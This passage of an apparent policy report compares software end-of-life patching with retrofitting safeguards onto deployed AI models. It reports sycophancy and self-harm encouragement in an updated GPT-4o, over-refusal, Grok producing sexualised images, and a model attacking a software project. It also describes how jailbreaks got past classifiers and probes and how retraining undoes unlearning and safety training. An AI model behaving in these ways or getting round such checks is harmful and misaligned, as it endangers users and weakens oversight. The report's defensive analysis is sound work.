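Reclaim Hosting patched all the websites it managed within a day, and most customers had to do nothing. For customers who ran their own PHP environments on its cloud service, it published patched versions and asked them to switch by 27 October. After that deadline, it began switching the remaining environments itself, which it could do only because the customers' software was still on its computers. Microsoft had no comparable way to update a hospital's computers if the hospital ignored its patch.

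### Do emergency patches reward people for staying on old systems?

If owners come to expect free patches after the end date, more of them may put off upgrading. An organisation that paid to move off XP got the same protection from WannaCry as one that stayed and downloaded the emergency patch. Some owners of PHP sites may not even know they need to upgrade, because their web host quietly patches the old version for them.

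The main reply is that unpatched machines also put people other than their owners at risk. A program like WannaCry uses each infected computer to attack others, so refusing to patch old machines endangers even people who have upgraded. Hospital patients did not choose the operating system in an MRI scanner, and often the hospital could not change it either. Microsoft's exceptions also covered only a few flaws, and XP users went without fixes for most of the others, so they still had a good reason to upgrade.

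The argument for an exception is therefore strongest when a flaw can spread or seriously harm third parties, and much weaker when an owner has knowingly accepted a risk that falls mostly on itself.

Nobody seems to have measured how much emergency patches delay upgrades, but the PHP figures suggest that they do not stop people from upgrading altogether. Just after PHP 7.4 lost support in 2022, nearly nine in ten WordPress sites ran an unsupported version of PHP. That share has since fallen to 31% despite unofficial patching. It might have fallen faster without the patches, but more sites would have been exposed in the meantime.

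Vendors can also limit the delay, as Microsoft does with its doubling price for Windows 10 updates. Reclaim Hosting chose a stricter approach. It used to keep old versions of PHP available for customers whose websites needed them, but after PHP2Shell it decided to remove each version when official support ends.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, vendors mostly decided for themselves how long to support their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a minimum support period for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must choose a support period that reflects how long people can reasonably expect to use the product. It must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Manufacturers must also show buyers the month and year in which support will end.

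During that period, the manufacturer must deal with security flaws without delay, including flaws in third-party components. Security updates must be free unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Each update must remain available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product breaks the Act's security requirements, it must immediately correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the product, as appropriate.

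A software manufacturer is allowed to fix only the latest version if users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without spending more on hardware or software. Offering Windows 11 to somebody whose PC cannot run it would not meet that condition. A developer that replaced an open-weight model with a safer but much larger one would face a similar objection, since some users would need new computers to run it.

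The Act does not require emergency patches after the support period, so Microsoft's decision to patch XP would still be voluntary. It also does not require anyone to stop using an unsupported product.

Open-source projects often have few staff and no income from the people who use their work. The PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development, reportedly has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The Act therefore places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some serious problems, but do not have to provide five years of updates and cannot be fined under the Act.

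The PHP Foundation would probably count as a steward, so PHP's four-year cycle could continue. A company that sold a product containing PHP would have the full duties of a manufacturer. If PHP dropped support for the version in that product, the company would have to upgrade to a newer version or fix the old one another way.

Under the regulation as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 and will cover products already on the market by then only if a later change counts as a substantial modification. The reporting duty covers those older products even without such a change.

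The Act will probably do little about harmful answers from AI models. It leaves most purely online services to other laws, and it defines software as computer code, which may or may not include model weights. It also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which clearly covers a flaw that lets an intruder take over a chatbot's server but probably doesn't cover a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

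### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most software flaws have a definite fix, even if it is hard to find. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of the PHP2Shell flaws. PHP limits the memory each request can use. A request that hit the limit while PHP was setting up some of its internal data could leave that data unfinished, and PHP might later use it as if it were complete. Engineers knew what PHP should do instead and could test whether a repair worked.

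A developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but every proposed repair had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes to many add-ons written by other people. Work stalled repeatedly, which the foundation calls a "structural failure". The problem became the top priority only on 11 August 2026, when outside researchers reported a way to exploit the flaw. The fix came out ten weeks later.

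A language model that can explain how to make a nerve agent may have no faulty part to repair. It draws on general chemistry knowledge that is spread through its weights and also helps students and drug researchers. The developer can train the model to refuse or screen its answers with a classifier. Both make a harmful answer less likely, but a user may still find wording that gets past them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws. A similar rule requiring AI developers to "fix" their models would need to specify how often a model could still fail.

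People who keep old open-weight models can also have different motives from people who run old software. Hospitals wanted protection from WannaCry but failed to install the patch because of poor management, old equipment or lack of time. Better warnings and easier updates can help with all of these problems. But someone who downloaded an open-weight model to misuse it will not want a safer version, however easy it is to install. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can change or retire it without users' cooperation.

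## Which safeguards can be added after deployment?

The developer of a hosted model can add some safeguards in an afternoon, but others require training the model again from scratch. This depends mostly on where the safeguard acts. Account checks apply before anyone reaches the model, classifiers run alongside it, and further training changes its weights. Data filtering has to happen before the developer trains the model.

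Safeguards built deeper into a model generally take longer to add and are harder to remove for someone with the weights. Safety training and unlearning are exceptions, because they can take weeks to add but are still easy to undo. Developers rarely publish how long such changes take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What the developer needs | Likely time to add | If the user holds the weights |
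|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and usage limits | Control of access | Hours to weeks | They no longer apply |
| System instructions | Control of the text the model receives | Hours to days | The user can delete them |
| Input and output classifiers | Control of the computers running the model | Days if the classifier exists, months if not | The user can leave them out |
| Monitors of internal activity | The same, plus access to the model's internal activity | Days to weeks | The user can leave them out |
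| Further safety training | The weights and suitable examples | Weeks | It is part of the new weights, but easy to undo |
| Unlearning | The weights and examples of what to remove | Weeks | Retraining usually brings the knowledge back |
| Filtering of pretraining data | A new training run | Months | It largely survives in tests so far |

### Account checks and system instructions

A developer can ask users to prove who they are, limit how many requests they make, or reserve risky features for approved users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. A developer could also restrict an old model this way, keeping it available to known customers who depend on it and closing it to everyone else.

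Account checks leave the model unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to retest its answers, but users may have to hand over identity documents or wait for approval. The checks don't cover people who run a downloaded copy, because they have no account to check.

System instructions are text that the developer puts before each conversation, such as an instruction not to help with a certain kind of request. Editing them takes minutes, but testing takes longer because a new instruction can affect answers on unrelated subjects. They work only to the extent that the model follows them. Developers can train a model to prioritize these instructions over user requests, but an older model may have had less of this training. With open weights, whoever runs the model, not necessarily the developer, writes the instructions.

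### Classifiers as an added layer

Classifiers are the best-tested safeguard that a developer can add to a finished model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field and could help a non-expert through a long process such as making a weapon.

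The team started with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allowed explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not helping somebody acquire restricted ones. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the team varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known kinds of jailbreak. The team trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

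If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain only the classifiers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some did extract harmful information. One attempt initially looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A developer that adds a classifier to an existing model therefore needs to test the whole system, including the surrounding software.

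The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so these results do not show that the newer version would have held up as well.

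Anthropic has since redesigned the system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks got past the earlier design because each classifier checked only part of the exchange. The new classifier checks the request and answer together. This increased the safeguard's computation by about 50%, so the team added a first check that uses much less computation and screens all traffic. In the final version, that check passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

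The whole system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. If that generation added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1%. Under a test like ALARP, a developer might have argued that a 24% increase was grossly disproportionate for an old model with few users, but it would struggle to argue that about 1%.

The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system classifies live requests without acting on the results. A developer could test a classifier on an older model this way before switching it on. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the redesign explains little of the drop.

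The evidence that the new system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, and no jailbreak worked on all eight target questions. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, and the difference between four and one could partly be luck.

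Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that people can find jailbreaks for classifiers in general with little effort. Either way, a developer that adds a classifier should expect to keep updating it.

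According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, releasing a classifier with an open-weight model still has some value, because the classifier can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and save other companies from building their own.

### Monitors that read internal activity

The cheap check in Anthropic's new system is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity instead of its text. As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe turns these into a score:

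score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Anthropic's probe averages its results over several tokens so that one odd word does not block a harmless answer.

Probes add little computation because they reuse what the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

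Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because an attacker's request can look much like a network defender's. The best probes classified requests about as well as the Gemini 2.5 Flash model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the cases the probe was uncertain about, about 8% of the total, seemed to reduce errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

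The main difficulty was that probes often failed on text unlike their training examples. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. Long conversations and jailbreaks remained partly unsolved, and the new probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. An old model that businesses mainly use to process long documents would therefore need a probe tested on that kind of work.

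A developer also cannot simply move a probe from one model to another. The same position in the list of activations can represent something different in another model, and the list may be a different length. The Frontier Model Forum says that probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model, though this is often fairly quick. To add a probe to an older model, the developer has to run labelled examples through that model, record its activations and fit a new probe.

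Anthropic's 2026 system is harder to transfer to other models than the 2025 one. The earlier classifiers processed only text and could in principle have screened conversations with any model. The newer system's final score gives slightly more weight to a probe trained for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than to the full classifier. To protect an older Claude model in the same way, Anthropic would have to train another probe and test how well it worked with the classifier.

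### Recalibrating a classifier for an older model

Even a classifier that takes only text as input may need adjusting before it is used with an older model. It gives each request or answer a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The developer normally chooses the threshold using conversations with a particular model, but an older model may write differently or attract different users.

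Suppose a classifier's threshold blocks one in 2,000 harmless answers from a new model. An older model gives longer answers to chemistry questions, and the classifier scores these as slightly more suspicious, so the same threshold blocks one in 200 of the older model's harmless answers. At a million harmless requests a day, the older model would have 5,000 answers blocked by mistake instead of 500. Raising the threshold would reduce these mistakes but let more harmful answers through, so the developer needs to measure both kinds of error on the older model.

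*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared classifiers on answers that several models gave to jailbreak attempts. The classifiers' accuracy and the reliability of their confidence scores both varied considerably with the model that wrote the answer. Classifiers trained on answers from several models handled this variation better than those trained on answers from only one.

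*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports a similar problem when a search system adds documents to a user's request. The added documents sometimes changed how a classifier labeled an answer, and how often this happened depended on which of eight models had written the answer. Labels for one small Google model's answers changed least often with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier, but most often with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the classifier. A developer could not have predicted the result for one pairing of model and classifier from the result for another.

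The problem may be smaller for models from the same developer. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers protecting two different Claude models and did not think the difference between the models substantially affected the results. This is a reason to expect a modest adjustment, but checking is still necessary.

### Further safety training

A developer can also give an old model more refusal training, either with new examples or by rewarding the answers that people or another model prefer when comparing them. Either way, the developer needs enough time to test the result.

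The testing matters because fine-tuning changes the whole model and can affect far more than the requests that prompted it. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "over-refusal", where a model becomes so cautious that it declines ordinary medical questions. Other side effects are harder to foresee. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version, and did so, because it hosted the model.

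Safety training mostly changes how a model responds without removing its capabilities. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This may not matter much for a hosted model, since most users cannot retrain it. However, some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies have found weaknesses in those services. A developer that offers fine-tuning would also need to screen customers' training data.

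### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If it worked reliably, it would be close to an ideal retrofit, because the developer could take a dangerous subject out of an old model without building a new one. A common method reverses ordinary training for the unwanted material by minimising

loss = −(error on material to forget) + α × (error on material to keep)

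One method pushes the model to make more mistakes on the unwanted material and fewer on everything else. A number, α, sets how strongly the method protects the rest. Other methods scramble the model's activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the difference. One of their datasets paired twentieth-century events with their years, where knowing one date seldom helps in guessing another. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and asked it about the remaining fifth.

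Retraining the model on some of the dates it was meant to have unlearned also brought back the others, so most of the information had still been in the weights. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every unlearning method tested.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. The most recent comparison, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), covers twelve methods and four models. It includes attempts to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cyber-security from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

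Three of the methods barely changed the model. Four damaged it so badly that its performance on unrelated subjects also collapsed. The other five largely preserved its performance on general text, but modest retraining raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points on the material they were meant to remove.

After retraining, the damaged models recovered about one point at most because they were too broken to relearn much. A careless tester could mistake this for successful removal of the dangerous knowledge. A regulator that checked only whether retraining restored that knowledge might approve the worst models in the comparison.

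Even the most precise method on this model reduced accuracy by 28% on neighbouring subjects such as college biology and computer security, along with a 48% reduction on the hazardous questions. Retraining then restored 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions, probably most of what the model had lost. Legitimate users would have had a worse model, even though anyone willing to retrain it could have recovered most of the dangerous knowledge.

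Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, help explain why. They trained one small model on both wanted and unwanted material, and another only on the wanted material. They then trained the first to imitate the second until their answers were practically the same. When they retrained both on the unwanted material, the first still learned it much faster than the second. Its earlier knowledge had left traces in the weights that did not show in its answers.

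By contrast, a new model trained from random weights to imitate the same answers relearned the material about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The team also tried a method that needs less computing, which partly scrambles the weights of an unlearned model and then trains it to recover its useful abilities. At its strongest, this resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computing. That is still much closer to the computing needed for a new model than for a patch. Most of the tests used small models on simple tasks.

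*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. A new method that targets weaker patterns considerably reduced the recovery of removed knowledge, but has not made removal permanent.

For a hosted model, hiding hazardous knowledge may be enough, and the developer may not need to change the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's activations away from a subject while it runs. Accuracy on hazardous cyber-security questions fell from 43% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point. The developer has to choose the right layer and steering strength for each model, and anyone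 running a downloaded copy could skip the steering.

### Filtering what a model learns

Because knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer might try to keep the model from learning it. Filtering removes dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to keep the models from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with a public set of relatively harmless questions on related subjects. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter discarded all of these. Another used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Filtering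 took about a day and a half on 80 powerful chips, less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on the biological questions but about as well as before on other subjects. They also substantially resisted relearning the biology when the team retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

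The difference was even clearer after ordinary retraining. When the team trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, one of the best safeguards of the older kind quickly stopped working, while the filtered models learned no more about the dangerous subjects. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally weakening the protection.

Filtering left several dangers in place:

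- The models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the prompt or that a search tool found.
- No safeguard in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.
- Filtering seems to work for detailed technical knowledge, but other studies have found it much less useful against general tendencies such as abusive language.

The experiment also had limits. The models performed much worse than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much training, and that an attacker who can retrain a model can probably use more. They think good data may be the main obstacle, since the relatively harmless research set they used cost its creators more than $200,000.

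Rathi and Radford have since made the method more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The effect grew with model size, which is promising for much larger models, although the trend may not continue indefinitely.

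Filtering data can also have little effect. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suggest that the details of the filter may matter a great deal. Some knowledge is too useful to remove. The Frontier Model Forum points out that material on pathogens also helps with vaccines. It adds that a model may work out something dangerous from texts that are harmless separately.

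### Why a better data filter means a new model

A developer that invents a better filter for training data cannot apply it to a model that has already been trained. Each document changed the model's weights slightly, and later documents changed them again, so the developer cannot subtract what the model learned about one subject. Unlearning attempts this, with the results described above. The reliable way to benefit from the new filter is to apply it to the training data and train again.

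The result is a different model, even if the developer uses the same design and name. Its weights are new, so it may answer differently on subjects unrelated to the filter. The developer has to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests, and businesses that built products on the old model have to check that those products still work. If the filter is faulty, the developer may discover this only at the end and have to start again.

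This safeguard also costs far more to add after training. For O'Brien and colleagues, filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training a new model. Applying the same filter to an existing model would mean paying for the whole training run again, which costs more than 100 times as much as the filtering alone. The extra cost almost disappears if the developer was already planning to train a successor.

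A developer would probably add a classifier to the old model and filter the training data for the next one. If the old model has open weights, the copies people already have will still contain whatever it learned.

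## What have developers done with hosted models already in use?

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, drew up an early list of what the developer of a hosted model could do after release. They argued that tests before release would miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable, such as connecting it to other software. They described five kinds of response:

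- blocking certain users, or keeping only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or restricting features, for example by filtering answers or stopping customers from fine-tuning the model;
- prohibiting some uses, such as those where a failure could cause serious harm; and
- shutting the model down.

A developer could combine these restrictions, for instance by closing a model to the public while keeping it open to emergency services. The list does not cover open-weight models, because developers could not enforce most of the restrictions on them.

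O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected shutdowns to become harder as more products came to depend on each model. Microsoft had withdrawn its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days, so few people can have relied on either. Developers have since had to make similar decisions about models with far more users.

### Anthropic's stronger protections

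In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block detailed help with biological weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. The company calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Until then, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, all its models had run under the weaker ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests.

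Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the new model would significantly help somebody with basic scientific training make such a weapon, so it added the protections as a precaution, not in response to an accident or public complaint.

Anthropic does not appear to have extended these safeguards to the models it had already released, although it had tried the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. Before launching Opus 4, it offered outside researchers rewards for getting past the classifiers on that model. It then moved the programme to Opus 4. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that even Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2.

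There is some evidence that the protections later spread more widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for "relevant models" in May 2025, which could mean more than Opus 4. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the February 2026 policy as meaning that these protections should continue to apply to Anthropic's models "across the board". But Anthropic had retired Sonnet 3.7 five days before that policy took effect. The only remaining model older than Opus 4 was Claude Haiku 3, which was less than two months from retirement.

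Anthropic had a reasonable argument for not deploying the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. It had judged the model to be well below the capability level that required ASL-3, so the classifiers might have removed very little risk. The resources required would have been a weaker argument, since Anthropic expected the classifiers to increase computing only moderately and already had them working on that model.

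Sonnet 3.7 turned out to have only nine months left, which also weakens the case for upgrading it. However, Anthropic did not announce the model's retirement until October 2025. A nuclear operator that cited a short remaining life as a reason not to upgrade would have needed a fixed closing date when it made the decision.

Anthropic planned to keep upgrading Opus 4, and to strengthen the classifier against any new jailbreak within days to weeks of its discovery. Older models benefited less from this work, and safety gains often come with a successor model. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less when the institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project.

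### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known reversal took about five days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and completed the rollout the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Users, AI experts and former executives objected to ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The changed instructions gave users some protection in the meantime.

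The cause lay partly in the update's training, in which OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the metrics looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

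OpenAI could reverse the update easily because it still had the previous version and customers had had only a few days to get used to the new one. The rollback removed a fault that OpenAI had just introduced, but it did not make GPT-4o safer than it had been in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style.

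### xAI's limits on Grok

xAI was slower to accept that it had a problem. Users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Journalists who asked about this at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

In early January 2026, xAI limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. The company said this would help it hold people accountable for breaking the law or its rules. Anyone who paid could still use the feature, and the criticism continued.

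X's safety team announced stronger limits on Grok on 14 January, according to the company post cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. The team said it had added technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis for all users, including subscribers. DW quotes a second measure, which blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

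The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working. Anyone relying on the company's announcement would have thought the problem was solved. To check a restriction like this, a regulator would need to test the product itself from several countries, since one of the two limits depended on the user's location.

xAI introduced both sets of limits within about a week, so most of the delay seems to have come from deciding to act. The pressure came from users, lawmakers and regulators, and the scandal also helped prompt a ban in the EU.

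### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o twice. It first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after many users complained. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

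On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced its second attempt to retire GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving most users 15 days' notice. Organisations with business or education accounts could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand for the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. It may also represent many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in spring 2025, reported 500 million weekly users, and 0.1% of that would be 500,000.

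Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and others used it for creative work. OpenAI said it had since made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, with more choice of personality. One long-standing subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained instead that GPT-4o had become so restricted that even questions about Airbnb set off warnings. The subscriber did not have this problem with two other OpenAI models. If this was typical, OpenAI had been adding safeguards to GPT-4o in its last months and had annoyed some of the people who most wanted to keep it.

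OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California and alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision to retire GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement or give safety as a reason.

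OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left most versions running on its API, which lets businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It plans to shut down the last main text versions there on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the removal from ChatGPT. If GPT-4o was too dangerous for ChatGPT's users, people using other companies' chatbots built on the same model had much the same reason to worry.

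### Pinned versions and products that break

Businesses often choose a fixed version of a model, which is called pinning. For example, a company might ask for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of whatever version OpenAI currently offers as GPT-4o. It can then test its product against that version without worrying that the model will change.

Pinning makes it harder to add safeguards. Customers choose a pinned version because the developer promises not to change it, and retraining the model breaks that promise. Adding a classifier doesn't change the weights, but it can still change what the customer receives. For example, a hospital's software for summarising medical records might get a refusal when a record describes a poisoning, even though the hospital hasn't changed anything.

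Withdrawing a model causes more obvious failures. Before Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make told its customers that any automated task using either model would stop working. Its notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, listed a replacement for each model, but customers had to find the affected tasks and switch models themselves.

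Switching to a newer model can require more than changing the model's name in the software. Some newer Claude models reject settings that older ones accepted, including temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Software that uses an unusual temperature must be rewritten to work with these models. Customers may also not know which models they depend on. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about OpenAI's planned model shutdowns, one developer complained that OpenAI's list included the general name gpt-4-turbo but left out the dated version it pointed to.

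O'Brien, Ee and Williams had already recommended that developers agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict a model, and that they arrange a fallback for essential services. OpenAI provides a small part of such a fallback. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period in which organisations can keep using some older models while they adapt.

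### Copies run by cloud partners

Large cloud companies also sell access to models, sometimes on systems the developer does not operate. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's retirement dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages. Those services set their own dates, so a Claude model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it.

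Developers can still upgrade safeguards on models that their partners host. Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 classifiers would work consistently on its partners' systems, although some of the slower monitoring that looks for jailbreaks afterwards would work differently. A developer that wants a safeguard to reach every hosted copy has to arrange this with each partner, preferably before an emergency.

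### How much notice do customers get?

OpenAI's minimum notice before retiring a model from its API depends on the kind of model, while Anthropic has one minimum for all its publicly released models. Some resellers add their own rules. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice but may follow the developer's timetable for models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Models | Minimum notice | Recent example |
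|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised versions and image models | 3 months | gpt-image-2: 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | May be as short as 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: nearly 3 months |

OpenAI allows itself to give less than six months' notice before shutting down a model if safety or legal compliance requires it. Otherwise, a dangerous model could keep running for months. The company has also given shorter notice without citing either reason. On 14 October 2026, it told API customers that GPT-4o, which appears to be a generally available model, would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

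Even the longest of these periods is short compared with those for industrial equipment, but models also have shorter service lives. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after releasing it. A safeguard that takes three months to build and test would have protected that model for less than a year, even if Anthropic had started work on the day of release. Short service lives favor cheap safeguards that developers can add quickly over those that require much retraining.

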